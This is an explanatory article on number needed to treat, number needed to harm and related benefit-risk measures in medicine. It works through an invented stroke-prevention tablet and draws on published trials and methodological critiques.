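# Number needed to treat, number needed to harm, and quantitative methods for weighing benefit against risk

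## Why benefits and harms are hard to compare

Benefit-risk assessment means comparing the good a medical treatment does with the harm it causes, so that a patient, doctor or regulator can decide whether to use it. Nearly every drug that works also harms some of the people who take it. Drugs that stop blood from clotting, for example, prevent strokes and heart attacks but make bleeding more likely for the same reason. Since the late 1980s, researchers have developed several tools for weighing benefit against harm. The best known are the number needed to treat and the number needed to harm, which are the numbers of people a doctor would have to treat for one more of them to benefit or to be harmed. Other tools are closer to a decision procedure, in which the user lists every effect that matters, gives each a weight and adds up the results.

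Methods for weighing benefit against risk are needed because a treatment's benefits and harms are usually different in kind. No laboratory measurement can put a stroke, a stomach bleed and a year of nausea on a common scale. Even when a trial leaves no reasonable doubt that a drug works, it may not settle whether anyone should take it.

American law requires the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to find a new drug both effective and safe before a company may sell it. According to the FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), a guidance document for drug companies, a drug is effective if there is substantial evidence that it has the effect its maker claims for it. Because all drugs can have adverse effects, a drug is considered safe if its benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA can therefore reject a drug with a proven effect. The guidance gives the example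 of a drug whose benefits are modest or vary widely between patients, and whose serious, irreversible harms are hard to predict. The agency may conclude that the harms outweigh the benefits even though some patients would accept the risk. Jim Smith, the director of the agency's Office of New Drug Policy, says in an episode of the FDA's *Guidance Recap Podcast* that this weighing follows no set formula because every case is different.

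### What a trial reports

Much of the evidence for such judgements comes from randomised controlled trials. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to choosing what trials should measure, lists three basic parts of such a trial: a treatment and a comparator, random allocation of participants between the two, and one or more outcomes. The comparator, which the other group gets, may be a placebo, another treatment or nothing at all. Because the allocation is random, investigators can attribute a later difference between the groups to the treatment, unless the difference arose by chance. An outcome is anything they record to measure the treatment's effects, including side effects as well as benefits.

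A trial report presents its outcomes one at a time. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the manual for a widely used checklist for reporting randomised trials, recommends giving the number of people analysed for each outcome, the result in each group, and the size of the difference with its margin of error. The checklist has a separate item for harms. The report therefore contains separate comparisons for deaths, strokes, bleeding and so on, but no total that combines them.

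Benefits and harms are sometimes easy to compare. *Number Needed to Treat (or Harm)* (Tramèr and Walder, 2005) describes a trial in high-risk surgical patients, with 997 in each group. In one group, doctors guided treatment with a pulmonary artery catheter, a thin tube that measures pressures in and near the heart. In that group 78 patients died in hospital, compared with 77 in the other. Eight of the catheter patients had a pulmonary embolism, a blockage of an artery in the lungs, and none of the other patients did. Judging the catheter takes no special method, because it led to a serious harm and no gain in survival. The comparison is harder when a treatment has both benefits and harms.

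### An invented drug

In a hypothetical two-year trial, 1,000 people take a daily tablet to prevent strokes and another 1,000 take a placebo. Strokes fall from 60 people in the placebo group to 40 in the drug group. However, major bleeds rise from 10 to 18, and the number of people with persistent nausea rises from 50 to 150.

Dividing each count by the 1,000 people in the group gives the event rate, which for strokes is 6% on placebo and 4% on the drug. The placebo rate also estimates the baseline risk, the share of people who have the event without the treatment over a stated period. The period matters because a 6% risk of stroke over two years is much worse than a 6% risk over ten. In a real trial each rate would have a margin of error, but this section treats them as exact for now.

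On the simplest reading, about 940 of the 1,000 people who took the tablet would not have had a stroke on placebo either, 40 had a stroke despite the tablet, and the remaining 20 avoided a stroke because of it. Nobody can tell who those 20 are, and the eight extra people who bled may not be among them. The tablet may therefore help one person and harm another, and a patient deciding whether to take it knows only the chances.

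### Relative and absolute effects

Two accurate sentences describe the stroke result. The tablet prevented one third of strokes, or the tablet spared two people in every hundred a stroke. The arithmetic behind them is short:

- Relative risk reduction = (rate on placebo − rate on drug) ÷ rate on placebo = (6% − 4%) ÷ 6% = 33%.
- Absolute risk difference = rate on placebo − rate on drug = 6% − 4% = 2 percentage points, or 2 people in every 100.

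The absolute difference is called the absolute risk reduction when the event becomes rarer, as strokes do here, and the absolute risk increase when a harm becomes more common. The order of subtraction is reversed for an increase.

| Outcome over two years | Placebo (1,000 people) | Drug (1,000 people) | Relative effect | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 60 | 40 | 33% fewer | 2 fewer per 100 |
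| Major bleed | 10 | 18 | 80% more | 0.8 more per 100 |
| Persistent nausea | 50 | 150 | 200% more | 10 more per 100 |

Only the last column allows a comparison between the rows. A relative effect is a fraction of that outcome's own baseline, and the baselines differ. The 33% reduction applies to 60 strokes per thousand people, and the 80% increase applies to 10 bleeds. Comparing the percentages directly would suggest that the tablet causes more bleeds than it prevents strokes, but per thousand people it causes 8 bleeds and prevents 20 strokes. Absolute differences can be compared because they share a denominator, the people who took the drug. For every hundred of them, there are 2 fewer strokes and 0.8 more bleeds.

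Zaitoon, Abdul-Ghani and DeFronzo (2026) argue in *Relative risk reduction is not enough* that relative risks alone cannot balance the events a treatment causes against the events it prevents. They cite ASCEND, a trial that compared aspirin with placebo in people with diabetes. Over an average of 7.4 years, 8.5% of people given aspirin had a serious vascular event such as a heart attack or stroke, compared with 9.6% of those given placebo, while 4.1% had a major bleed, compared with 3.2%. The absolute benefit and harm were therefore close to even, at 1.1 percentage points fewer vascular events and 0.9 points more major bleeds. Expressed as relative changes, the same results are about 12% fewer vascular events and 29% more bleeds, which makes the harm look much larger than the benefit.

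Mixing the two scales does more damage than choosing the wrong one. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* uses the term "mismatched reporting" for stating benefits in relative terms and harms in absolute ones, which makes the benefit look larger and the harm smaller. In its example, the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that issues advice on screening, reported that sigmoidoscopy, an examination of the lower bowel, reduced the risk of death by 59%. The panel reported bowel perforations as occurring in roughly one in 1,000 to 10,000 examinations with a rigid instrument. A study cited in the same article found that cancer screening guidelines mixed the scales in this way about half the time. A mismatched advertisement for the invented tablet could truthfully promise a third fewer strokes, with less than one extra bleed per hundred people.

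The effect also occurs in doctors. *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation of Absolute Risk* cites earlier experiments in which they were more inclined to prescribe a drug that halves the risk of death than one that lowers it from 2% to 1%, although both descriptions can fit the same drug. The CONSORT manual recommends reporting both the relative and the absolute effect for outcomes that either happen or do not. According to *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*, reviews published since CONSORT first appeared found that only 8% to 20% of trials did so, and that relative effects were reported much more often than absolute ones. Readers who want to compare benefit with harm therefore often have to calculate the absolute difference in risk themselves.

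Relative effects are still useful because they tend to vary less between groups of patients than absolute differences, which depend on baseline risk. Zaitoon and colleagues therefore recommend using both for an individual patient, by multiplying the relative effect from the trial by the patient's own baseline risk, provided that the trial's relative effect applies to similar patients.

Absolute risk reduction = baseline risk × relative risk reduction

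For someone with a 6% risk of stroke over two years, the invented tablet gives the trial's own result, two fewer strokes per hundred people. At a baseline risk of 12% the same one-third reduction prevents four, and at 1.5% it prevents half a stroke per hundred. If the increase in bleeding stays at 0.8 per hundred throughout, the tablet prevents five times as many strokes as it causes bleeds in the high-risk patients, and causes more bleeds than it prevents strokes in the low-risk ones. (In practice the risk of bleeding varies between patients too, so the fixed 0.8 is a simplification.)

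Cook and Sackett (1995) give a similar example in *The number needed to treat*, in which drugs that lower blood pressure cut strokes over five years by 40% in two groups of patients. In moderate hypertension the rate falls from 20% to 12%, or eight fewer strokes per hundred people. In mild hypertension it falls from 1.5% to 0.9%, or 0.6 fewer per hundred. They remark that for patients at low risk the gain may be too small to justify the toxicity and the cost, even though the identical 40% reduction would suggest treating both groups "with equal vigour".

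The average result of a single trial can hide the same contrast. *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* describes a hypothetical treatment that lowers every participant's risk by a quarter and does no harm. Across the whole trial, it prevents an average of two events per hundred people. It prevents five per hundred among high-risk participants but only one per hundred, half the average, among the typical participants who make up most of the trial.

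The Antithrombotic Trialists' Collaboration pooled individual patients' data from many aspirin trials in *Aspirin in the primary and secondary prevention of vascular disease* (2009). It concluded that low-dose aspirin has a definite and substantial net benefit for many people who already have a disease of blocked arteries. For people without such a disease, whose baseline risk is much lower, it judged the net value uncertain because the bleeding aspirin causes might cancel the benefit.

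### Measuring, listing and valuing

Even if everyone accepts the figures for the invented tablet, counting events is a poor way to weigh its benefits against its harms. A count treats a stroke, a major bleed and a case of nausea as equally important, and hardly anyone believes they are. Per thousand people over two years, the tablet prevents 20 strokes and causes 8 major bleeds and 100 cases of persistent nausea. Counting all of these gives 20 events prevented and 108 caused, so the tablet appears to do much more harm than good. Leaving out the nausea reverses the result, with 20 events prevented and 8 caused.

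Using trial results to make a decision involves three separate tasks: measuring each effect, listing the effects that matter, and deciding how much each one matters.

The evidence on harms is often weaker than the evidence on benefits. A trial that is large enough to detect a benefit can be far too small to detect a rare harm. If the invented tablet caused fatal liver failure in one person in 5,000, a trial with 1,000 people on the drug would have about a four in five chance of including no cases. Smith describes a similar problem in the FDA podcast. A few months after the agency approved natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, two patients developed a life-threatening brain infection that had not appeared in the trials. The company withdrew the drug, but the agency later concluded that the benefits still outweighed the risks and let it return with regular monitoring of patients.

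Published reports may also omit harms that occurred in a trial. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a review of 133 trial reports from six general medical journals in 2006 and 2007, of which 27% had no information on severe adverse events and 48% had none on patients who withdrew because of one. A later review of 196 trials of invasive pain treatments found better reporting, with 85% giving the absolute risk of harms in each group. Where gaps remain, they bias the comparison of benefits and harms.

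The choices made in listing a treatment's effects can change the answer, as leaving out the nausea did. A bleed inside the skull, for example, is a harm of aspirin and can also be a kind of stroke. The ASCEND investigators counted it as a major bleed and excluded it from the vascular events. If they had included it in both categories, a reader comparing the two totals would have counted the same event twice.

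Trial results can't settle how much each effect should count, because that depends on what the event means for a patient. In a comparison by Tramèr and Walder, the best single doses of anti-sickness drugs prevent vomiting after surgery in about 20 of every 100 high-risk patients. Antibiotic-coated catheters, placed in the large veins for up to a week, prevent a bloodstream infection in about 5 of every 100. Tramèr and Walder still regard the catheters' smaller effect as likely to matter clinically, because a bloodstream infection can kill and vomiting seldom does.

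A larger trial of the tablet would give more exact values for the 20, the 8 and the 100, and it might reveal a harm that the first trial missed, but it could not establish how many cases of nausea are as bad as one stroke. Two people who accept every figure in the table may still choose differently. A woman whose father lost his speech to a stroke may put up with months of nausea to lower her own risk of stroke by two percentage points, while a man who cooks for a living may give up the tablet after a fortnight.

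## How the number needed to treat and the number needed to harm are calculated

The number needed to treat (NNT) is 1 divided by the absolute risk reduction. If a drug prevents a stroke in 2 of every 100 people, the absolute risk reduction is 0.02, so a doctor has to treat 50 people, on average, to prevent one of them from having a stroke. The number needed to harm (NNH) is calculated the same way for an event that the treatment makes more common, using the absolute risk increase.

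*An Assessment of Clinically Useful Measures of the Consequences of Treatment* (Laupacis, Sackett and Roberts, 1988) introduced the NNT in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Seven years later, Cook and Sackett still described it as a new measure. Researchers at the time usually summarised a treatment's effect with the relative risk, the relative risk reduction or the odds ratio, which divides the odds of the event under treatment by the odds without it. For the invented tablet, the odds of a stroke are 40 to 960 on the drug and 60 to 940 on placebo, so the odds ratio is 0.65. Cook and Sackett thought the odds ratio did not help with clinical decisions.

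The NNT is the inverse of the absolute risk reduction, so it adds no information. Both measures account for baseline risk, which relative measures leave out. Advocates of the NNT argued that people would find it easier to use. Cook and Sackett expected doctors to grasp a number of patients more readily than a difference between probabilities. Tramèr and Walder likewise call the absolute risk reduction abstract and hard to apply in practice, whereas the NNT indicates the effort needed for each good result. Researchers later tested these claims about how people read numbers.

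### From event rates to numbers needed

Each figure is one divided by a difference between two event rates, written as decimals:

- NNT for stroke = 1 ÷ (0.06 − 0.04) = 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50.
- NNH for major bleeding = 1 ÷ (0.018 − 0.010) = 1 ÷ 0.008 = 125.
- NNH for persistent nausea = 1 ÷ (0.15 − 0.05) = 1 ÷ 0.10 = 10.

Over two years, one fewer person has a stroke for every 50 who take the tablet instead of placebo, one more has a major bleed for every 125, and one more has persistent nausea for every 10. A good treatment has a low NNT and a high NNH. The lowest possible NNT is 1, which would mean that everyone had the event without the treatment and nobody had it with the treatment. Tramèr and Walder remark that NNTs below 5 are rare in practice. A single dose of an anti-inflammatory painkiller after a minor operation, such as having a wisdom tooth removed, is an exception. Doctors need to treat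 only two or three patients for one more to have at least half of their pain relieved over six hours than would have with placebo.

The words "one more" and "one fewer" are essential. *Concept of the Number Needed to Treat for the Analysis of Pain Relief Outcomes* warns that readers can easily mistake the NNT for the number of patients a doctor must treat to see one good outcome. That would be badly wrong for the invented tablet. Of 50 people who take it, 48 go two years without a stroke, but 47 would have done so on placebo. The NNT reflects only this difference of one person.

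### Confidence intervals that pass through infinity

A second trial of the same tablet would give somewhat different figures. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated trials. For an NNT, they first find the interval for the absolute difference and then invert both ends. With 1,000 people in each group, the simplest version for strokes is:

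- Standard error = √(0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 1,000 + 0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 1,000) = 0.00974.
- Margin of error = 1.96 × 0.00974 = 0.0191, or 1.91 percentage points.
- Interval for the reduction = 2 ± 1.91, or from 0.092 to 3.91 percentage points.
- Interval for the NNT = 100 ÷ 3.91 to 100 ÷ 0.092, or from about 26 to about 1,090.

The interval is lopsided because dividing by a number close to zero gives a very large result. A true NNT of 26 would make the tablet about twice as effective as it appeared, while one of 1,090 would make it nearly useless. This range is slightly too narrow. Buonaiuto, Mangiacotti and colleagues (2026), in *Strengths and pitfalls of NNT and NNH in early breast cancer escalation trials*, report that the simple formula often understates the uncertainty, and used the more accurate Newcombe-Wilson method. For the tablet's strokes, that method raises the upper end from about 1,090 to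 about 1,220 and hardly changes the lower end.

If one more person on the tablet had had a stroke, 41 instead of 40, the simple interval for the difference would have included zero. The interval for major bleeds already does. The tablet increased major bleeds by 0.8 percentage points with a margin of 1.03, so the interval runs from a decrease of 0.23 points to an increase of 1.83. Inverting the upper end gives an NNH of about 55. Inverting the lower end gives an NNT of about 436, because there the tablet prevents bleeds. Written as an ordinary range of NNHs, this would be "−436 to 55", which doesn't contain the trial's estimate of 125.

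Altman (1998) explained the problem in *Confidence intervals for the number needed to treat*. When a treatment makes no difference, the absolute difference is zero and the NNT is infinite, so infinity lies in the middle of the scale, not at its end. In the bleeding interval, the NNH rises from 55 at the harmful end to infinity, where the tablet causes no extra bleeds. Beyond that point the tablet prevents bleeds, and the NNT falls from infinity to 436. Altman proposed writing out this whole range, including infinity. He also preferred the abbreviations NNTB and NNTH, for the number needed to treat for one more person to benefit or to be harmed, so he would have given the bleeding result as NNTH 125 (NNTH 55 to ∞ to NNTB 436). The table below uses the more common abbreviations, NNT and NNH.

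| Outcome over two years | Difference per 100 people (95% interval) | Number needed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 2 fewer (0.09 to 3.91 fewer) | NNT 50 | NNT 26 to 1,090 |
| Major bleed | 0.8 more (0.23 fewer to 1.83 more) | NNH 125 | NNH 55 to ∞ to NNT 436 |
| Persistent nausea | 10 more (7.4 to 12.6 more) | NNH 10 | NNH 7.9 to 13.5 |

Tramèr and Walder also calculate an NNH of 125 for pulmonary embolism in the trial of pulmonary artery catheters, but with an interval from 74 to 402, it is much more precise than the tablet's. Both trials found about eight extra cases per thousand people. But the comparison group in the catheter trial had no embolisms, whereas in the tablet trial 10 people on placebo and 18 on the tablet had a major bleed, a difference that chance could more easily explain.

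Before Altman's article, investigators often omitted the confidence interval when a result was not statistically significant, or printed only half of it. Altman cites a comparison of two anti-sickness drugs, ondansetron and droperidol, whose published interval stopped at infinity. The missing half ran from infinity to an NNT of 9.1 in ondansetron's favour. McQuay and Moore had concluded that no useful interval exists in such cases and that researchers should report only the estimate.

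Tramèr and Walder partly side with McQuay and Moore. In one study, a very low dose of droperidol had an NNT of 16 for preventing sickness, with a confidence interval that crossed infinity and ended at an NNH of 11. The interval therefore includes the possibility that an anti-sickness drug causes vomiting, which they dismiss as making no pharmacological sense. For this reason, they think it may be useful to ignore the interval in comparisons with placebo. Their objection to the harmful end of the interval is reasonable, but a reader who sees only "NNT 16" cannot tell that the dose may do nothing.

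Buonaiuto and colleagues used Altman's approach to calculate NNTs from ten trials of intensified treatment for early breast cancer. In monarchE, a trial that added the drug abemaciclib to hormone therapy, the NNT to prevent one death within five years was 100. The confidence interval ran from an NNH of 193 through infinity to an NNT of 39. Buonaiuto and colleagues did not consider such results evidence of benefit.

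The same feature of the scale makes NNTs awkward to analyse. *Definition, Identification, and Estimation of the Direct and Indirect Number Needed to Treat* (2025) notes that chance alone can give a helpful treatment a negative NNT, and that estimates from repeated samples can form two separate peaks. If a drug has a small benefit, some trials will give large positive values and others large negative ones, with a gap between them because no NNT can lie between −1 and 1.

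### Baseline risk, time and comparator

The tablet's NNT of 50 applies to people with a 6% risk of stroke over two years. If the tablet also prevents one third of strokes in people with a baseline risk of 0.6%, their risk falls to 0.4% and the NNT is 1 ÷ 0.002, or 500. With the same one-third reduction at a baseline risk of 12%, the NNT is 25.

Cook and Sackett used NNTs on ward rounds and found that adjusting them for individual patients took time and sometimes produced mistakes. They proposed a shortcut in which the doctor estimates the patient's baseline risk as a multiple, f, of the typical risk in the trial, then divides the trial's NNT by f. If the trial's NNT is 50, a patient with a tenth of the trial's risk has an NNT of 50 ÷ 0.1 = 500, as before. The shortcut works only if the relative risk reduction is the same at every level of baseline risk, as it is in their blood-pressure example.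 In that example, the NNT to prevent one stroke over five years is 13 in moderate hypertension and 167 in mild hypertension.

Trials in unusually sick patients can give very low NNTs. Tramèr and Walder describe a small trial of bisoprolol, a heart drug, given around the time of vascular surgery. Within 30 days, 9 of 53 patients without the drug had died of cardiac causes, compared with 2 of 59 who received it, an NNT of 7.4. Half of the patients had already had a heart attack, and the 17% death rate without the drug is far above what most anaesthetists see. Similar trials in patients at lower risk found a smaller benefit.

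An NNT also has to be stated for a specific time period. Treating 50 people for two years is not the same as treating 100 people for one year, because a drug's effect may grow, shrink or start late. In monarchE, the NNT for preventing a recurrence of invasive cancer or a death fell from 21 at three years to 15 at five. In the trial of neratinib that Buonaiuto and colleagues analysed, the NNT rose over time, from 16 to 20.

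Many published NNTs don't account properly for follow-up time. Suissa (2015), in *The Number Needed to Treat: 25 Years of Trials and Tribulations in Clinical Research*, explains that the event rates should be the proportions of people who have had the event by a fixed time after joining the trial. When patients join at different times or leave early, investigators can estimate those proportions with the Kaplan–Meier method, which allows for unequal follow-up. Suissa gives the example of a trial of a diuretic in 3,845 very elderly people with high blood pressure. Its investigators used events per person-year and reported that treating 94 people for two years would prevent one stroke. The Kaplan–Meier curves put the two-year rates at 3.8% on placebo and 2.2% on the drug, which gives an NNT of 63.

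The error can be much larger. Suissa constructed a hypothetical one-year trial in which 60% of the patients dropped out early. Counting the cases of liver failure gave one of the drugs an NNT of 12, while the correct method gave 77. Suissa cites a survey of papers published in 2009 in four major medical journals, which found that 60% of those with varying follow-up had calculated the NNT incorrectly, but found no errors in those with fixed follow-up. *Do studies calculate the NNT appropriately?*, a note in the *Drug and Therapeutics Bulletin*, reports a later appraisal in which nearly a third of studies did not follow basic recommendations for the calculation.

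The NNT depends just as much on the comparator. If an older drug already lowers the two-year stroke rate to 5%, the invented tablet's NNT against that drug is 1 ÷ (0.05 − 0.04) = 100. If the older drug lowers the rate to 4%, the same as the tablet, the NNT is infinite. Someone who compares a published NNT of 50 for one drug with 100 for another therefore needs to check which comparator each trial used.

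### Why pooled NNTs mislead

A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials, usually to get a more precise estimate. Smeeth, Haines and Ebrahim (1999) argue in *Numbers needed to treat derived from meta-analyses* that averaging the trials' absolute differences to get a single NNT is usually misleading, because trials of the same treatment often recruit patients with very different baseline risks.

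Suppose two equally large trials test the invented tablet, one in people with a 12% baseline risk of stroke and the other in people with a 0.6% risk. The tablet prevents a third of strokes in both. The absolute reductions are 4 and 0.2 percentage points, which average 2.1, so the pooled NNT is 48. But the NNT is 25 in the first trial and 500 in the second, so the pooled figure is wrong for the patients in both.

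Smeeth and colleagues found a wider spread in real data from trials of programmes that tackled several risk factors at once after a heart attack. When they applied the same relative risk reduction to the trials with the highest and lowest rates of coronary death, the five-year NNTs were 2 and 317. The usual statistical models for combining trials assume either that there is one true effect or that the trials are a random sample of possible effects. Neither assumption suits absolute differences, because investigators choose whom to recruit and where.

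Differences in trial length cause a similar problem. Suissa discusses a meta-analysis of 22 trials of tiotropium, an inhaled drug for chronic lung disease, that reported an NNT of 16 "over one year" to prevent one flare-up, although the trials lasted between 3 and 48 months. The NNT was 72 in the three-month trials, 15 in the one-year trials and 250 in the four-year trials. The benefit seems to vanish in the longest trials, probably because most patients in both groups have at least one flare-up within four years.

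Smeeth and colleagues recommend pooling the relative effects instead and applying the result to the patients' own baseline risk. Statins, for instance, lowered the risk of all cardiovascular events by 31%, so the NNT for one year of treatment is 64 for people with a 5% annual risk and 645 for those with a 0.5% annual risk. They also caution that the NNT depends on the outcome chosen. Counting every kind of vascular event gives a smaller, more impressive NNT than counting deaths alone.

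### One person in fifty

The trial measured average stroke rates in two different groups of people, so we can't tell from its NNT of 50 whether the tablet saves one person in 50 from a stroke and does nothing for the other 49. To find out whether the tablet helped a particular woman, an investigator would have to compare what happened to her on it with what would have happened to her without it, and only one of these can happen.

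*Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) illustrates the problem with a trial in which 10% of patients die in both groups. The results would be the same whether the drug had no effect on anyone or saved 10% of patients and killed a different 10%.

Their formulas limit how many people the invented tablet could spare a stroke and how many it could give one. Let B be the share of people it spares a stroke, and H the share it gives a stroke they would not otherwise have had. The trial shows that B − H = 2%. B cannot exceed 6%, the share of people who have a stroke on placebo, so B lies between 2% and 6%, and H between 0% and 4%. Among 50 people, the tablet may spare one person a stroke and cause none, or it may spare three and cause two. The second possibility is plausible for a drug that causes bleeding, since a bleed inside the skull can be a stroke.

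The simple picture is correct only if the tablet never causes a stroke in anyone who would not otherwise have had one. Statisticians call this assumption monotonicity. *Definition, Identification, and Estimation of the Direct and Indirect Number Needed to Treat* makes the general point that, without monotonicity, the inverse of the NNT is an average difference and not the probability that a given person benefits.

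Even when a drug harms nobody, an NNT of 50 may not mean that one in 50 patients avoids the event. Christensen and Kristiansen (2006), in *Number-Needed-to-Treat (NNT) – Needs Treatment with Care*, point out that drugs for slow diseases such as osteoporosis may only postpone a fracture or a heart attack. Suppose that strokes in the placebo group occur evenly over the two years, at 2.5 a month, and that the tablet delays every stroke by eight months. The 20 strokes due in the last eight months then happen after the trial ends, so the investigators count 60 strokes in the placebo group and 40 in the treated group. The NNT is still 50, although the tablet has delayed a stroke for 60 people and prevented none.

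Mueller and Pearl argue that data on people who choose their own treatment can sometimes help show how many people a drug helps and how many it harms. In their invented example, a drug for a deadly disease raises survival from 21% to 49% in both men and women, so both sexes have an NNT of about 3.6. In a survey of men who choose for themselves whether to take the drug, 70% survive. Only 21% would survive if no man took it, so at least 49% must be men who took the drug and would have died without it. No more than 49% can benefit, since that is the survival rate when every man takes it. The average gain is 28 points, so the drug must also kill 21% of men. The same calculation for women, whose survival in the survey is different, shows that 28% benefit and none are harmed.

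These conclusions depend on the survey being unbiased and on the drug having the same effect on people who choose it as on people assigned to it. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that clinical experts rarely rely on the second assumption. Researchers also disagree about whether the extra information should change the decision. According to *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026), Mueller and Pearl want doctors to consider the separate chances of benefit and harm, while Dawid and Senn defend the standard rule of treating whenever the average effect is favourable. For a health service that counts every stroke equally, preventing three strokes and causing two is as good as preventing one and causing none. People who think causing a stroke is worse than failing to prevent one will disagree, but they cannot use the NNT to choose between the two cases because it is the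 same in both.

### Do patients and doctors understand it?

Some statisticians prefer not to invert the risk difference. *Reduction in number to treat versus number needed to treat* objects that the NNT hides the event rates. A fall in strokes from 6% to 4% and one from 52% to 50% both give an NNT of 50, although the patients face very different risks. Newcombe, after whom the more accurate interval is named, replied to Altman's article in a 1999 letter to the *BMJ*, whose heading stated that absolute risk reduction "is less likely to be misunderstood".

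Defenders reply that authors can fix most of these faults by reporting more. Chatellier, Zapletal and colleagues (1996), in *The number needed to treat: a clinically useful nomogram in its proper context*, called the NNT a meaningful way to express a treatment's benefit. Smeeth and colleagues criticised pooling but still thought the NNT could be useful if authors stated the setting, the period, the outcome and the baseline risk. Tramèr and Walder ask for a similar list, including the comparator. This answers the technical objections, but a reader who has all that information can work with the absolute difference directly. The remaining argument for the NNT is the claim that people find it easier to understand.

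There was little evidence for that claim when use of the measure spread. In *Medical doctors' perception of the "number needed to treat" (NNT)*, Halvorsen, Kristiansen and colleagues (2003) observed that few studies had checked whether doctors or patients interpreted the NNT adequately, despite its widespread use. In one of those studies, *Number needed to treat: easily understood and intuitively meaningful?* (Kristiansen and colleagues, 2002), interviewers described a hypothetical drug against heart attacks to 675 Danes, face to face, and asked whether they would agree to take it. Each person heard one NNT, chosen at random from 10, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400.

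About 80% agreed to take the drug, whichever number they heard. The number evidently had little influence on the decision, even though a drug with an NNT of 10 prevents 40 times as many heart attacks as one with an NNT of 400. Some of those who refused had misinterpreted the number. The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because people who hear a single NNT have nothing to compare it with. Someone offered both drugs might well prefer the one with an NNT of 10. But patients at a doctor's office often hear about only one drug too.

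Experiments with doctors have mostly tested whether the way a result is presented changes their opinion of a treatment. Tramèr and Walder cite studies in which clinicians rated treatments as less effective and were less willing to prescribe them when they saw NNTs instead of relative risk reductions. Smeeth and colleagues report the same pattern in patients, general practitioners, hospital doctors and the people who buy health services. Since relative reductions make small benefits look large, the more cautious response may have been the better one, and it is not evidence that anyone misunderstood the NNT.

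*Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who design decision aids for patients, nevertheless warns that patients understand the NNT poorly and that it may make a treatment seem more effective. Both findings can be right if an NNT makes a treatment look less effective than a relative risk reduction does, but more effective than an absolute risk reduction does.

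Natural frequencies, the usual alternative, are counts out of a fixed number of people, such as 60 strokes per 1,000 people without the tablet and 40 with it. Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2009) compared several formats in a randomised trial, *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction on Decisions about Taking Statins*, and concluded that natural frequencies were probably the most suitable. *Patient-reported outcomes in meta-analyses* cites a systematic review that reached a similar conclusion for most patients and health professionals, and suggests the NNT as another option for readers who already know it.

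*Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population*, a review, goes further and relays advice to avoid the NNT with the general public. That advice accompanies a result that matches the Danish survey, with 80% of participants in favour of the drug regardless of the NNT, so it should not count as separate evidence. The review also summarises earlier work by Lipkus, who found that people compare risks more easily when the figures share a denominator. NNTs and NNHs have different denominators because they fix the number of events at one and let the number of patients vary. A patient who hears that the tablet has an NNT of 50 for stroke and NNHs of 125 for bleeding and 10 for nausea has to remember that a small number is good for the NNT and bad for the NNHs. Counts per 1,000 people avoid this problem because a larger difference always means a larger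 effect.

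## Setting one number against the other

The simplest way to combine an NNT and an NNH is to divide one by the other. The likelihood of being helped or harmed (LHH) is the NNH divided by the NNT. For the invented tablet:

- LHH for stroke against major bleeding = 125 ÷ 50 = 2.5.
- LHH for stroke against persistent nausea = 10 ÷ 50 = 0.2.

The tablet therefore prevents five strokes for every two major bleeds it causes, but only one stroke for every five cases of nausea. Because each number needed is the inverse of an absolute risk difference, the LHH is also the absolute risk reduction divided by the absolute risk increase. Dividing the 20 strokes prevented per thousand people by the 8 bleeds caused gives the same 2.5. A higher LHH means that the treatment prevents more events for each harm it causes.

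According to *Benefit-risk methodology project* (Holden, 2010), researchers who use NNTs generally hold that a drug's NNT should be lower than its NNH, which means an LHH above 1. The tablet passes that test on bleeding but fails it on nausea because nausea is common. The LHH does not account for severity, so it would still be 0.2 if the 100 extra people with nausea had died instead.

IMI PROTECT's *Benefit-risk ratio*, a worked example from a European research programme on drug safety, has the same weakness. It compares the multiple sclerosis relapses that natalizumab prevents with the extra cases it causes of the brain infection that led to its temporary withdrawal. For every thousand patients, there are about 260 fewer relapses and one extra infection. The ratio looks overwhelmingly favourable, but it gives a relapse, from which patients often recover, the same weight as an infection that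 can kill them. IMI PROTECT acknowledges that the method assumes every benefit and risk is equally important.

An unweighted comparison can still be useful when the two events are about equally serious. Suissa discusses inhaled corticosteroids for chronic lung disease, which prevent flare-ups but can cause pneumonia. Comparing the drugs' net effects suggested that the extra pneumonias may outweigh the flare-ups prevented, particularly over longer periods, even though flare-ups are much more common than pneumonia. Suissa warns, however, against comparing mild flare-ups that patients can treat at home with pneumonias that put them in hospital.

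### Giving each harm a weight

Holden, Juhaeri and Dai (2003), in *Benefit-risk analysis*, proposed adjusting the NNH for how much patients mind the harm. In a separate review the same year, Holden (2003), in *Benefit-Risk Analysis*, demonstrated the approach with hypothetical data on drugs for rheumatoid arthritis. The adjustment uses a relative weight, which states how bad the harm is compared with the event that the treatment prevents:

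Adjusted NNH = NNH ÷ relative weight

If a major bleed counts as half a stroke, the tablet's adjusted NNH for bleeding is 125 ÷ 0.5 = 250. Treating 250 people would therefore cause as much harm from bleeding as one stroke, whereas treating only 50 would prevent one stroke. The weights here are invented, but Holden's method takes them from patients' stated preferences.

When a treatment has several harms, the user multiplies each absolute risk increase by its weight, adds the results and divides 1 by the total, as IMI PROTECT's *RV-NNH (Relative Value adjusted Number Needed to Harm)* explains. Suppose that 50 cases of persistent nausea are as bad as one stroke, which gives nausea a weight of 0.02. The combined figure for the tablet is then 1 ÷ (0.008 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.02) = 1 ÷ 0.006, or about 167.

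IMI PROTECT criticises this measure for penalising the harms without combining benefit and harm in one number. It also notes that the adjusted NNH can approach zero, which makes it hard to interpret. For example, if a headache drug killed one patient in 100 and a death counted as 1,000 headaches, the adjusted NNH would be 1 ÷ (0.01 × 1,000) = 0.1. This can't be read as a count of patients. It means that the expected harm per patient is equivalent to ten headaches.

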